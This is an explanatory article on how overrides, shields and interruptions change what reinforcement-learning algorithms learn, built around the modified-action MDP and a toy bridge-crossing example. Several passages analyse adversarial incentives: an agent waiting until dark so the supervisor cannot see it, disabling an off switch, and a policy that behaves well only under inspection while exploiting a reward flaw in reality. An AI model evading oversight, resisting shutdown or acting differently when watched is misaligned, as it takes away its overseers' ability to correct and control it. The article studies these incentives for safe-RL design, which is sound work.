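# How Overrides and Shields Change What a Reinforcement Learner Optimises

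## Chosen actions, executed actions and supervisors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and driving software. Some errors by a car or a robot arm are too serious to allow even once, so designers often add a supervisor, a person or program that can stop the agent's action and substitute another. When the supervisor does this, the agent learns from the consequences of an action it did not choose. The effect on learning depends on details that can seem minor, such as which update rule the agent uses, which action is recorded, and whether the supervisor remains after training.

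### States, rewards and values

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At every step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The agent then receives a reward $R(s,a)$, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$.

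The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises expected return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) covers the subject at book length.

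Most of the algorithms that matter here work with action values. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')} \, Q^\pi(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the agent does next. An agent with a correct table of the best achievable values only needs to look up the current state and take the action with the highest value (the "greedy" choice).

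Here is a task small enough to solve by hand. An agent at a place named Start has to cross a river. It can take a long bypass or go to a bridge, where it chooses how to cross.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | bypass | 4 | the episode ends |
| Start | bridge | 0 | the agent is at Bridge |
| Bridge | run | 10 | the episode ends |
| Bridge | walk | 6 | the episode ends |
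| Bridge | turn back | 1 | the episode ends |

Episodes last at most two steps, so discounting is unnecessary and $\gamma = 1$. "Bypass" is worth 4 whatever the agent would do elsewhere. The value of "bridge" depends on what happens at Bridge: 10 if the agent runs, 6 if it walks, and 1 if it turns back. The bypass is the better choice only if the agent would turn back. Interference at Bridge can therefore change what the agent should do one step earlier, at Start.

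### Q-learning and Sarsa

The agent starts without the table of values and must estimate it from experience. Two classic rules for estimating it differ in one term.

| Rule | Update after taking $a$ in $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$ |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \, [\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,]$ |
| Sarsa | $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \, [\, r + \gamma \, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,]$ |

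Both rules move the old estimate part of the way towards a target, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far. The target is the reward plus an estimate of what the next state is worth. Q-learning bases that estimate on the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa bases it on the action $a'$ that comes next.

Suppose the estimates at Bridge are already right, the estimate for "bridge" at Start is still 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The agent goes to the bridge and then, in a random exploratory step, picks "turn back". Q-learning uses the 10 for running and raises its estimate for "bridge" to 5. Sarsa uses the 1 for turning back and raises its estimate to 0.5.

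Q-learning is an off-policy method that learns the value of the greedy policy while the agent follows another. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random exploration. The textbook section *13.7 On-Policy Learning* explains that ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous where some mistakes carry large negative rewards, and that an on-policy learner takes the penalties from exploring into account.

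Sarsa stands for state–action–reward–state–action. In the pseudocode of *12 Learning to Act*, the agent carries out an action, observes the reward and the new state, selects its next action, updates, and then carries out the selected action. A supervisor intervenes between selection and execution, so the $a'$ in Sarsa's update rule could mean either the action the agent selected or the one executed.

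Off-policy learners ignore exploration and on-policy learners allow for it, but this distinction does not always hold for overrides. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that one way of extending Sarsa to overridden actions learns the same behaviour as Q-learning, even though Sarsa is on-policy.

### Two actions where there used to be one

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the action the agent picks is the one that happens. A supervisor can change that action, so we need to distinguish between chosen and executed actions. The chosen action is the one the agent's policy produces before any supervisor acts on it. The executed action is the one that reaches the environment and produces the reward. An override occurs when a supervisor's intervention makes the two differ. Langlois and Everitt add to the MDP a rule that gives the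 probability of each executed action, and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

Now put a supervisor on the bridge. Whenever the agent chooses "run", the supervisor substitutes "turn back" nine times in ten and misses the tenth. "Walk" and "turn back" always go through. On average, choosing "run" now earns

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$$

while executing "run" still pays 10, as it always did. So "run" has two values, depending on whether one means the choice or the deed. Without the supervisor the best plan is to go to the bridge and run, for 10. With the supervisor in place the best plan is to go to the bridge and walk, for 6. An agent that goes to the bridge and chooses "run" under supervision gets 1.9 on average, less than the 4 it could have had from the bypass.

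A supervisor might stop the agent from running because the planks are old, and running may weaken them so that they give way under whoever crosses next. The designer rewarded getting across quickly but included no term for damage to the bridge, so the agent receives 10 for running whether or not it damages the planks. The override is the only trace of the danger in what the agent records.

This situation is common, and carelessness isn't always the cause. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a hand-written reward may omit fine details, which the agent then exploits. They add that learning the reward from human feedback is also difficult, because people find it hard to convey constraints that rarely come into play. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe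 the constrained MDP, in which the agent receives information about harm separately from the reward. Each kind of harm has its own cost function, with a cap on the expected total. The agent on the bridge has rewards and a supervisor, but no such cost signal.

### Ways to override

The bridge supervisor works by replacement, the simplest method. Krasowski and colleagues describe it with a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which is 1 if a check verifies the action as safe and 0 otherwise. The executed action is then

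$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\psi(s)$ supplies the substitute. It may draw a safe action at random, or hand over to a failsafe controller that always does the same cautious thing in a given state. On the bridge the substitute is "turn back". Checks of this sort err on the side of caution: they may reject an action that was in fact safe, but they never pass one that is unsafe. The bridge supervisor falls short of that standard, since it lets one run in ten through. Human supervisors fall short of it too.

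Projection changes the action as little as possible. In place of a fixed substitute, the supervisor executes the safe action nearest to the chosen one:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a} \; \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1$$

Projection is a natural fit for robot arms. Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding a motor's torque limit even once can ruin the hardware, so the limit has to hold at every step. If the limit is 10 newton-metres and the policy calls for 14, projection sends 10. The method needs a measure of distance between actions, which is obvious for torques, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that there may not be one when actions are a list of separate options. On the bridge, for example, somebody would have to decide whether walking is closer to running than turning back is.

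Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The probabilities of the remaining actions keep their proportions and grow to fill the gap:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \varphi(s,a) \, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \text{ safe}} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose that at Bridge the policy gives "run" a probability of 0.5, "walk" 0.3 and "turn back" 0.2. Masking "run" raises "walk" to 0.6 and "turn back" to 0.4. Masking belongs with the other interventions because it prevents the agent from picking "run", which the unmasked policy would pick half the time. In one sense it is not an override, since nothing changes the action after the agent picks it.

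A human supervisor can block actions without a formal safety function. Langlois and Everitt mention this option for when unsafe states are difficult to specify formally, and one of their examples is a supervisor who keeps a car from driving off the road. The agent chooses to go straight on, the safety driver grabs the wheel, and the executed action is the driver's turn. For the learning algorithm, this is much like replacement, but no one can write down $\varphi$ or $\psi$ for the driver, who may step in late or allow an action he blocked before.

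### Before the choice or after it

A shield is an automatic supervisor that lets through the actions it judges safe and changes the others. The term comes from software verification, where Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed in 2015 attaching a shield to a running system to enforce safety properties. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea and the name into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which the AAAI conference published in 2018.

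Their shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, which is masking. A post-posed shield monitors the action the agent has chosen and changes it only if it is unsafe, which covers replacement and projection. Later work, such as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024), shortens the names to pre-shielding and post-shielding.

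Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate a shield with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The agent has to save energy, and must learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield does not take energy into account. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second add 6 litres, which could take the level past 99. At 94 litres the tank is still within its limits, but an agent that opens the valve there may have no safe action left a moment later.

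To find such limits, the designers treat safety as a game between the agent and its environment. They write the safety rules in a formal logic and supply a rough model of what the environment can do. In each round, the environment can pick any observation the model allows, and then the agent's side picks an action. An algorithm computes the states from which the agent's side can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows every action that is certain to lead to another such state and blocks the rest. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The computation doesn't use the reward, so a shield can guard against a danger that the reward leaves out.

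Some shields allow a limited amount of risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Their shield allows any action whose risk is below a user-set threshold. If no action qualifies, their pre-shield allows only the least risky ones. For a post-shield, the user also chooses the fallback, which can be as simple as doing nothing or braking.

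A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a changing list of allowed actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, even with a finished policy that no longer learns, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, Pranger and Könighofer note that a post-shield may bias the learning signal when it corrects an action. In the bridge example, an agent behind a pre-shield that bans running never chooses "run" and collects no data on it. Behind a post-shield, the agent keeps choosing "run", and the bias could come from what is recorded each time.

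### What decides the outcome

Suppose the agent chooses "run", but the supervisor overrides it and executes "turn back", and the environment returns a reward of 1. What the agent learns from many such overrides depends on which action it records, which reward it credits to that action, and whether the supervisor remains after training.

The agent can record either the chosen action or the executed one. Krasowski and colleagues call learning from the chosen action "naive" and learning from the executed action "safe action" learning. If the agent records "run, 1", its estimate for "run" settles around 1.9, the average of many ones and a few tens. If it records "turn back, 1", the estimate for "run" changes only on the one occasion in ten when the agent actually runs, and it settles at 10. The supervisor and the environment behave identically in both cases.

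The recorded reward is normally the one the environment gave for the executed action, but a designer can also subtract a penalty whenever the supervisor steps in. Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving an unsafe action that the shield has corrected either a punishment or the reward that its safe replacement earned.

They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either version. Punishing unsafe actions does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. An agent that receives the substitute's reward never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. But many supervisors, such as safety drivers, are there for training and, if all goes well, not afterwards. Langlois and Everitt say that in such cases the policy should not learn to rely on the interventions.

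On the bridge, an agent whose estimate for "run" is 10 will keep choosing "run" under supervision and receive 1.9 on average, although walking would yield 6. Once the supervisor leaves, it runs every time. An agent whose estimate for "run" is 1.9 walks under supervision and keeps walking afterwards if its estimates are frozen. If it is still learning and tries "run" after the supervisor leaves, it receives 10 each time, because the reward includes no penalty for running.

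## A formal model of modified actions

In the bridge example "run" is worth 10 as a deed and 1.9 as a choice, and an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has room for only one of these numbers. The modified-action MDP (MAMDP) of Langlois and Everitt makes room for both. It has six parts:

$$(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, P, R, \gamma, P_A)$$

The model keeps the states $\mathcal S$, the actions $\mathcal A$, the transition probabilities $P$, the rewards $R$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ of an ordinary MDP. It adds an action-selection function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed when the agent has policy $\pi$ and is in state $s$. Rewards and transitions depend on the executed action alone.

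For any policy $\pi$, the function produces a second policy, the executed policy:

$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

Langlois and Everitt call $\dot\pi$ the empirical policy and $\pi$ the virtual policy. If the two are equal for every $\pi$, nothing modifies the actions and the MAMDP is an ordinary MDP. The best policy in a MAMDP is the $\pi$ with the highest expected return when the actions come from $\dot\pi$.

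$P_A$ takes the whole policy as input, including what the agent would do in states other than its current one. This makes the model more general than a rule that reacts to one chosen action at a time.

### Writing down a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt's simplest example is masking, which permits only the actions in a set $\mathcal A^C(s)$. $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is $\pi(a \mid s) / Z(s,\pi)$ for a permitted action and 0 for any other, where $Z$ is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. If a policy gives all its probability to forbidden actions, $Z$ is zero and the formula is undefined, so a designer would have to add a fallback.

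The bridge supervisor, who turns back nine runs in ten, needs three lines. At Bridge,

$$\begin{aligned} P_A(\text{run}) &= 0.1\,\pi(\text{run}) \\ P_A(\text{walk}) &= \pi(\text{walk}) \\ P_A(\text{turn back}) &= \pi(\text{turn back}) + 0.9\,\pi(\text{run}) \end{aligned}$$

If a policy assigns probability 0.5 to running, 0.3 to walking and 0.2 to turning back, the executed policy assigns them 0.05, 0.3 and 0.65. The average reward at Bridge falls from 7 to 2.95.

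Some supervisors step in whatever the agent has chosen. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined interruptions of this kind in 2016, and Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, set their definition beside $P_A$. For a supervisor who looks only at the current state, it becomes

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \theta I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + [1 - \theta I(s)]\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

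Here $I(s)$ measures how strongly state $s$ warrants an interruption, $\theta$ scales the probability that an interruption takes effect, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy followed during an interruption.

Real interruptions tend to last several steps, so the current state may not show whether one is under way. Langlois and Everitt encountered this problem in a small grid task where a supervisor who has stopped the agent once keeps stopping it until the episode ends. They added a cell to the grid and had the first interruption move the agent there, so that its position showed whether it had been interrupted. Conrad and colleagues study drones whose pilot or collision-avoidance system takes over for a while. They let $P_A$ depend on the history of observations and actions, which also covers drones that see only part of the surrounding traffic.

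### Modifications without a supervisor

The definition does not require a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt also list hardware defects in a robot's actuators, exploration noise, policy compression and physical damage to the agent as causes of modified actions.

Exploration noise is easy to write down. If the agent acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and has $|\mathcal A|$ actions, then

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal A|}$$

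With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and the three actions at Bridge, a policy that always chooses to walk has an executed policy that walks 80% of the time. A faulty motor that sends the agent back nine times in ten when it tries to run has the same $P_A$ as the bridge supervisor. The model doesn't represent the purpose of a modification, so an algorithm that treats these two cases differently needs other information to distinguish them.

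Compression changes the policy itself. Engineers may store a neural network at lower numerical precision to fit it onto cheap hardware, and the rounded network can choose different actions from the one they trained. $P_A$ maps the original network to the behaviour of the rounded one. $P_A$ can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy, such as Langlois and Everitt's example of one who tries to interpret a policy network's hidden activations and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied.

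### When the environment can absorb the modification

Why not simply count the supervisor as part of the environment? For many supervisors this works. Suppose the supervisor's response depends only on the state and on the chosen action, written $c$. Then a fixed table $K(a \mid s, c)$ describes it completely, and

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \sum_c \pi(c \mid s)\, K(a \mid s, c)$$

On the bridge, $K(\text{turn back} \mid \text{Bridge}, \text{run}) = 0.9$. We can now build an ordinary MDP whose actions are choices:

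$$R_K(s,c) = \sum_a K(a \mid s,c)\, R(s,a) \qquad P_K(s' \mid s,c) = \sum_a K(a \mid s,c)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

In this new MDP, "run" has a reward of 1.9, and the rewards and transitions include the supervisor's effects. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction for a shield $\phi$ that always returns the same action for a given state and proposed action. The reward is $r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a))$ and the transition probability is $\mathbb P(\cdot \mid s, \phi(s,a))$. The result is a filtered decision process, which is the environment with the shield built in.

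The construction fails when the supervisor's response depends on what the policy would do elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt show this with a task that an agent can do in simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real). In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward.

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the agent arrives in Real, a supervisor first runs its policy on Sim. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort:

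$$P_A(\text{abort} \mid \pi, \text{Real}) = \pi(\text{exploit} \mid \text{Sim}) + [1 - \pi(\text{exploit} \mid \text{Sim})]\, \pi(\text{abort} \mid \text{Real})$$

Two policies can both choose "exploit" in Real and receive different rewards there. A policy that completes the job in Sim receives 3 in Real, while one that also exploits in Sim receives −3. Because the state and chosen action are the same, no single reward-table entry for "exploit in Real" can be right for both policies.

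Langlois and Everitt state the condition as $P_A$ being a function of $\pi(s)$. If $\pi(s)$ means the action the policy picks in $s$, this agrees with the table $K$. If it means the policy's probabilities in $s$, the condition is too loose, as another of their tasks shows. The task has one state and three actions, and $P_A$ favours actions the policy is unlikely to pick, with weights $\exp(-3\pi(a))$. If a policy always picks the first action, or always picks the second, the third is executed 49% of the time. If a policy tosses a coin between the first two, the third is executed 69% of the time, whereas it would still be 49% if the modification responded only to the chosen action.

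Masking also fails the strict test, because it moves the probability of "run" to the other actions in proportions that the policy sets. But with masking, a designer can delete the masked actions and keep an ordinary MDP with a shorter list of actions in each state.

### Two true statements about Q-learning

Two claims about Q-learning appear to contradict each other. Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning ignores modifications to its actions and eventually learns the best policy for the environment without them. Oh and colleagues conclude that any algorithm with the usual convergence guarantees, including Q-learning, can train behind a suitable shield and reach the best safe performance if the shield stays on.

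Both are right, because Q-learning solves whichever MDP its data describe, and the two agents record different actions. Langlois and Everitt's agent updates the value of the executed action, so its data describe the underlying MDP. Oh and colleagues' agent updates the value of the action it chose, so its data describe the filtered decision process.

The first claim also holds only if the supervisor sometimes misses. On the bridge, one attempted run in ten gets through, which is enough for the agent to learn the reward for running. If a shield blocks every attempt, an agent that records executed actions never gets a sample of "run", so its estimate for "run" stays at the initial value the designer chose. The agent settles on walking if that value is 0, but chooses "run" forever if it is 20.

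Methods differ in which action they record. In the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, 13 general-purpose replacement and projection methods fit one of the standard ways of recording. Eleven record the chosen action and two record the executed one. Six of the eleven also add a penalty for unsafe choices. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the chosen action suits on-policy algorithms, which are designed for data from their own current policy, and that the executed action may suit off-policy algorithms better. They also describe a fourth option, in which an unsafe choice produces two records: the chosen action with a penalty, and the executed action with its true reward.

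Many current algorithms split the learner into an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates their values. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic behind a shield should learn from the executed action. That alone does not make a learner ignore the shield, because the update also includes a value for the next state. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic learns from executed actions, but the algorithm passes the actor's next action through the safety filter before looking up its value. On the bridge, such a critic would value an executed "run" at 10. If the actor kept choosing "run", the critic would value going to the bridge at only 1.9. Q-learning would give 10 for both.

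Conrad and colleagues leave overridden steps out of the actor's training signal by setting the actor's advantage (the estimate of how much better an action did than the critic predicted) to zero on those steps. They argue that the reward on such a step cannot be credited to a proposed action that was never carried out. Their critic still trains on the returns from those steps, so its estimates include the effect of the overrides.

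### Two ways to avoid a modification

An algorithm that does respond to $P_A$ can do so in more than one way. Langlois and Everitt distinguish these ways using influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems. The agent chooses the value of a square decision node, a round chance node takes a value with a probability that depends on the nodes pointing to it, and a diamond-shaped utility node represents something the agent tries to maximise. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse standing on ice in the middle of three squares, with cheese probably to its right. The mouse's choice of left or right is a decision node $D$. The square where it ends up is a chance node $X$, because it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Getting the cheese is a utility node $U$. The diagram is $D \to X \to U$.

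In Langlois and Everitt's diagram of a MAMDP, the decision node is the whole policy $\Pi$. Each time step has a state $S_t$, an executed action $A_t$ and a reward $R_t$. The action-selection function $P_A$ is a separate chance node, with arrows to the policy and to every executed action. Since $P_A$ could have been different, we can train the same algorithm under two different supervisors and compare the policies. If they differ, the algorithm has what Tom Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive.

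A response incentive requires two routes from $P_A$ to the same reward, one through the policy and one around it. Where the routes meet determines the kind of incentive.

| Incentive | Route through the policy | Route around it | Meeting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial policy incentive | $P_A \to \Pi \to A_0 \to R_0$ | $P_A \to A_0 \to R_0$ | $A_0$, before the first route has reached a state |
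| Adversarial state incentive | $P_A \to \Pi \to A_0 \to S_1 \to A_1 \to R_1$ | $P_A \to A_1 \to R_1$ | $A_1$, after the first route has passed through a state |

An adversarial state incentive is a preference for reaching states in which modifications interfere less. Suppose the agent at Start can also wait until dark, which lowers its return by 1, and the bridge supervisor cannot see at night. Without a supervisor, the agent gets its highest return, 10, by crossing at once and running. With the supervisor, crossing by day yields at most 6, while waiting and then running yields 9. A learner that maximises its actual return will therefore wait only if there is a supervisor. The same incentive can lead an agent to disable an off switch before a supervisor can use it.

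An adversarial policy incentive is a preference for present actions, or for a form of policy, that avoid triggering a modification. One example is the agent at Bridge that walks by day because the supervisor stops runners. Another is a policy that behaves well only under inspection. In the simulation task, the agent first picks Sim or Real and lands in the other one 10% of the time. A policy that picks Real and completes the job in both places gets an average reward of 1.8. If it instead completes the job in Sim and exploits the flaw in Real, it gets 2.7, the most that any policy can get.

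The word "adversarial" therefore covers more than harmful behaviour. The supervisor presumably wanted the robot to walk across the old bridge, and a robot that avoids places where it might damage its own motors also has an adversarial state incentive. The diagrams show that a response is possible and where it would act, but not whether it is undesirable.

If we delete the arrows from $P_A$ to the executed actions, no path bypasses the policy and both incentives disappear. Langlois and Everitt use this reduced diagram for learners that ignore modifications, such as Q-learning with executed actions. The diagram describes the problem the algorithm in effect solves, which can differ from the process that generates its data.

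### The arrow into the policy

In a MAMDP the policy depends only on the state, even though there is an arrow from $P_A$ to $\Pi$. That arrow could suggest that the agent knows, before each action, what the supervisor will do to it, because an arrow into a decision node normally means that the agent can see the variable it comes from before deciding.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, justifies the arrow by noting that an agent may learn the interruption scheme from interruptions during training. Langlois and Everitt add that an algorithm doesn't need to observe $P_A$ directly, because training on samples already leads to different policies under different supervisors.

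Kenton and colleagues accept the dependence but object to drawing it as an information link. They use two graphs. The first shows only what happens within an episode. The agent's decision $D_t$ points to a chance node $X_t$, the possibly overridden decision, and only $X_t$ affects what happens next. No arrow runs from the modification back to the decision. The second graph adds a mechanism node for each variable, which holds the rule the variable follows. The mechanism $\widetilde D_t$ is the agent's decision rule, and $\widetilde X_t$ is the rule for overriding it. An arrow from $\widetilde X_t$ to $\widetilde D_t$ means that changing the override rule changes the decision rule, provided the agent can adapt to the change.

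If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and the mouse has many trials to learn this, it will start setting off away from the cheese. A single unexpected slip after it has finished learning changes where it lands that time, but not how it chooses a direction. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to trained programs. A frozen policy does not adapt to a new supervisor, so by their definition the agent is generally the training process, and a response incentive is a property of that process.

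So far the difference is mostly notation, though the new graph usefully gives the chosen action and the executed action separate nodes. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, also raise a more serious doubt. They found an influence diagram of a recommender system that supports opposite conclusions about the system's incentives depending on how the diagram is read, and they list Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications this calls into question. They propose trusting such diagrams only when no arrow points into the mechanism of any node other than a decision.

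The bridge supervisor meets that condition because the override rule is the same whatever the agent's policy. The supervisor who simulates the policy appears to fail it, because what happens to a decision in Real depends on the agent's rule for Sim. This puts an arrow from a decision rule into an override rule. For supervisors of this kind, the diagrams can suggest what could go wrong but don't prove it. This objection doesn't apply to Langlois and Everitt's results on what each algorithm learns, because they derive those results from the update equations.

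## What each learning rule optimises when actions are modified

The update equations of common algorithms serve four objectives. In an ordinary MDP, all four have the same solution, the policy with the highest expected return. When something modifies the agent's actions, the solutions can differ, and one objective may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt work out what a learner learns under each objective. Their learners record the executed action, so $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after the environment receives $a$, even if the agent chose a different action.

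### Reward maximisation

The plainest objective is to find the policy that brings in the most reward:

$$\pi^{\text{RM}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t \;\middle|\; \Pi = \pi\right]$$

An evolution strategy optimises this objective directly. It runs slightly different versions of a policy, adds up the reward each version earns, and shifts the policy towards the versions that earned more. It does not track which action in which state produced the reward.

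Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is the best policy in the modified-action MDP. This follows directly from the definitions, because the rewards in the formula already come from executed actions and the best policy is the one that maximises their expected sum.

A reward maximiser therefore has both kinds of adversarial incentive. In the bridge example, it walks during the day or, if it can, waits until dark and runs.

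Direct reward maximisation needs a lot of data because it uses only the total reward and does not use the structure of states and actions. Langlois and Everitt say it is relatively rare in reinforcement learning for this reason.

### Bellman optimality

Q-learning aims at a table of values that satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

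These equations do not contain the action-selection function $P_A$. The reward and the next state depend only on the executed action, and the maximum is over every action, including those the supervisor would block. The equations are therefore the same as those for the environment without a supervisor, and they have the same solution. This is the second proposition, that a policy and a table of values satisfy Bellman optimality in the modified-action MDP exactly when they are optimal in the underlying MDP.

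A learner with this objective has no incentive to hide from a supervisor or disable an off switch, because it estimates no gain from either. It also estimates no loss from damaging itself, because a broken motor modifies its actions just as a supervisor does. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning ignores interruptions, and the proposition extends their result to modifications that depend on the policy in any way.

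### Virtual policy value

Sarsa's update uses the next action $a'$, and with a supervisor there are two candidates for it. In the virtual version, $a'$ comes from the agent's own policy:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')} \, Q_\pi(s',a') \qquad\quad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Virtual Sarsa samples $a'$ from its policy in the new state purely for the update. The supervisor may then execute something else.

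$P_A$ is absent from this equation too. If $\pi$ always picks the action with the highest value, the average over $a' \sim \pi$ equals the maximum over $a'$, and the equation becomes the Bellman optimality equation. The third proposition therefore gives the same result as the second. The solution is the best policy for the environment without the supervisor, and neither adversarial incentive arises. A designer who wants an agent that ignores modifications can keep Sarsa, as long as the update uses the agent's own next choice.

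### Empirical policy value

In the empirical version, $a'$ is the action that the supervisor lets through or substitutes:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')} \, Q_\pi(s',a') \qquad\quad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the left-hand equation is the ordinary value equation with the executed policy $\dot\pi$ in place of $\pi$. The values are therefore the true values of the underlying MDP under $\dot\pi$, which is Langlois and Everitt's fourth proposition. Each value is the expected return if the environment receives $a$ now and the supervisor acts as usual from the next step on.

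The right-hand equation picks the action that would be best to execute, but the supervisor may change the agent's choice before it is executed. Empirical Sarsa therefore accounts for modifications at every later step but ignores any modification at the current step. It has an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive.

This blind spot does no harm if the modification does not depend on the agent's choice. Exploration noise is equally likely to replace any choice with a random action, so the best action to execute is also the best to choose. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) studies exploration that never fades and that selects the action at each rank with a fixed probability. It proves that ordinary Sarsa then learns the best policy available under that exploration.

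In a small example with three states and a discount factor of 0.9, one action is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half its actions are exploratory, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, and the alternative is now better because the first action leads towards a state where a random mistake loses a lot of reward. Sarsa adapts to this correctly. The bridge supervisor differs because it acts only when the agent chooses "run".

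### Solving the bridge example

Any learner that records executed actions learns the true rewards at Bridge and prefers to run, as long as some attempts to run are not overridden. The learners differ in how they value going to the bridge.

| Learner | "Run" at Bridge | "Bridge" at Start | Policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed actions | 10 | 10 | bridge, run | 1.9 |
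| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 10 | bridge, run | 1.9 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 10 | 1.9 | bypass | 4 |
| Q-learning, chosen actions | 1.9 | 6 | bridge, walk | 6 |
| Reward maximisation | no estimate | no estimate | bridge, walk | 6 |

Agents trained with Q-learning on executed actions or with Virtual Sarsa predict a return of 10 but receive 1.9. Further training does not correct this, because the agent attributes each failed run to the action "turn back".

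Empirical Sarsa computes the value of "bridge" from the actions the supervisor executes, and gets 1.9. The bypass is worth 4, so the agent takes the bypass. Walking across the bridge would be better, but the agent misses this plan because it still ranks running first at Bridge, and would try to run if placed there.

Q-learning on chosen actions solves the filtered decision process, in which "run" is worth 1.9. It reaches the same policy as the reward maximiser, with far less data. This agreement depends on the supervisor responding only to the current state and choice.

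### Do the algorithms get there?

An objective describes where a learner would come to rest, which leaves open whether it arrives. Langlois and Everitt answer with one general theorem about updates of the form

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha_t\,[\,R + \gamma\, Q_t(S',A')\,], \qquad A' \sim \Lambda_t(S', Q_t)$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is the rule that supplies the next action for the update. Q-learning uses the greedy choice, Virtual Sarsa uses the agent's own policy, including exploration, and Empirical Sarsa uses the distribution that results when the supervisor modifies that policy.

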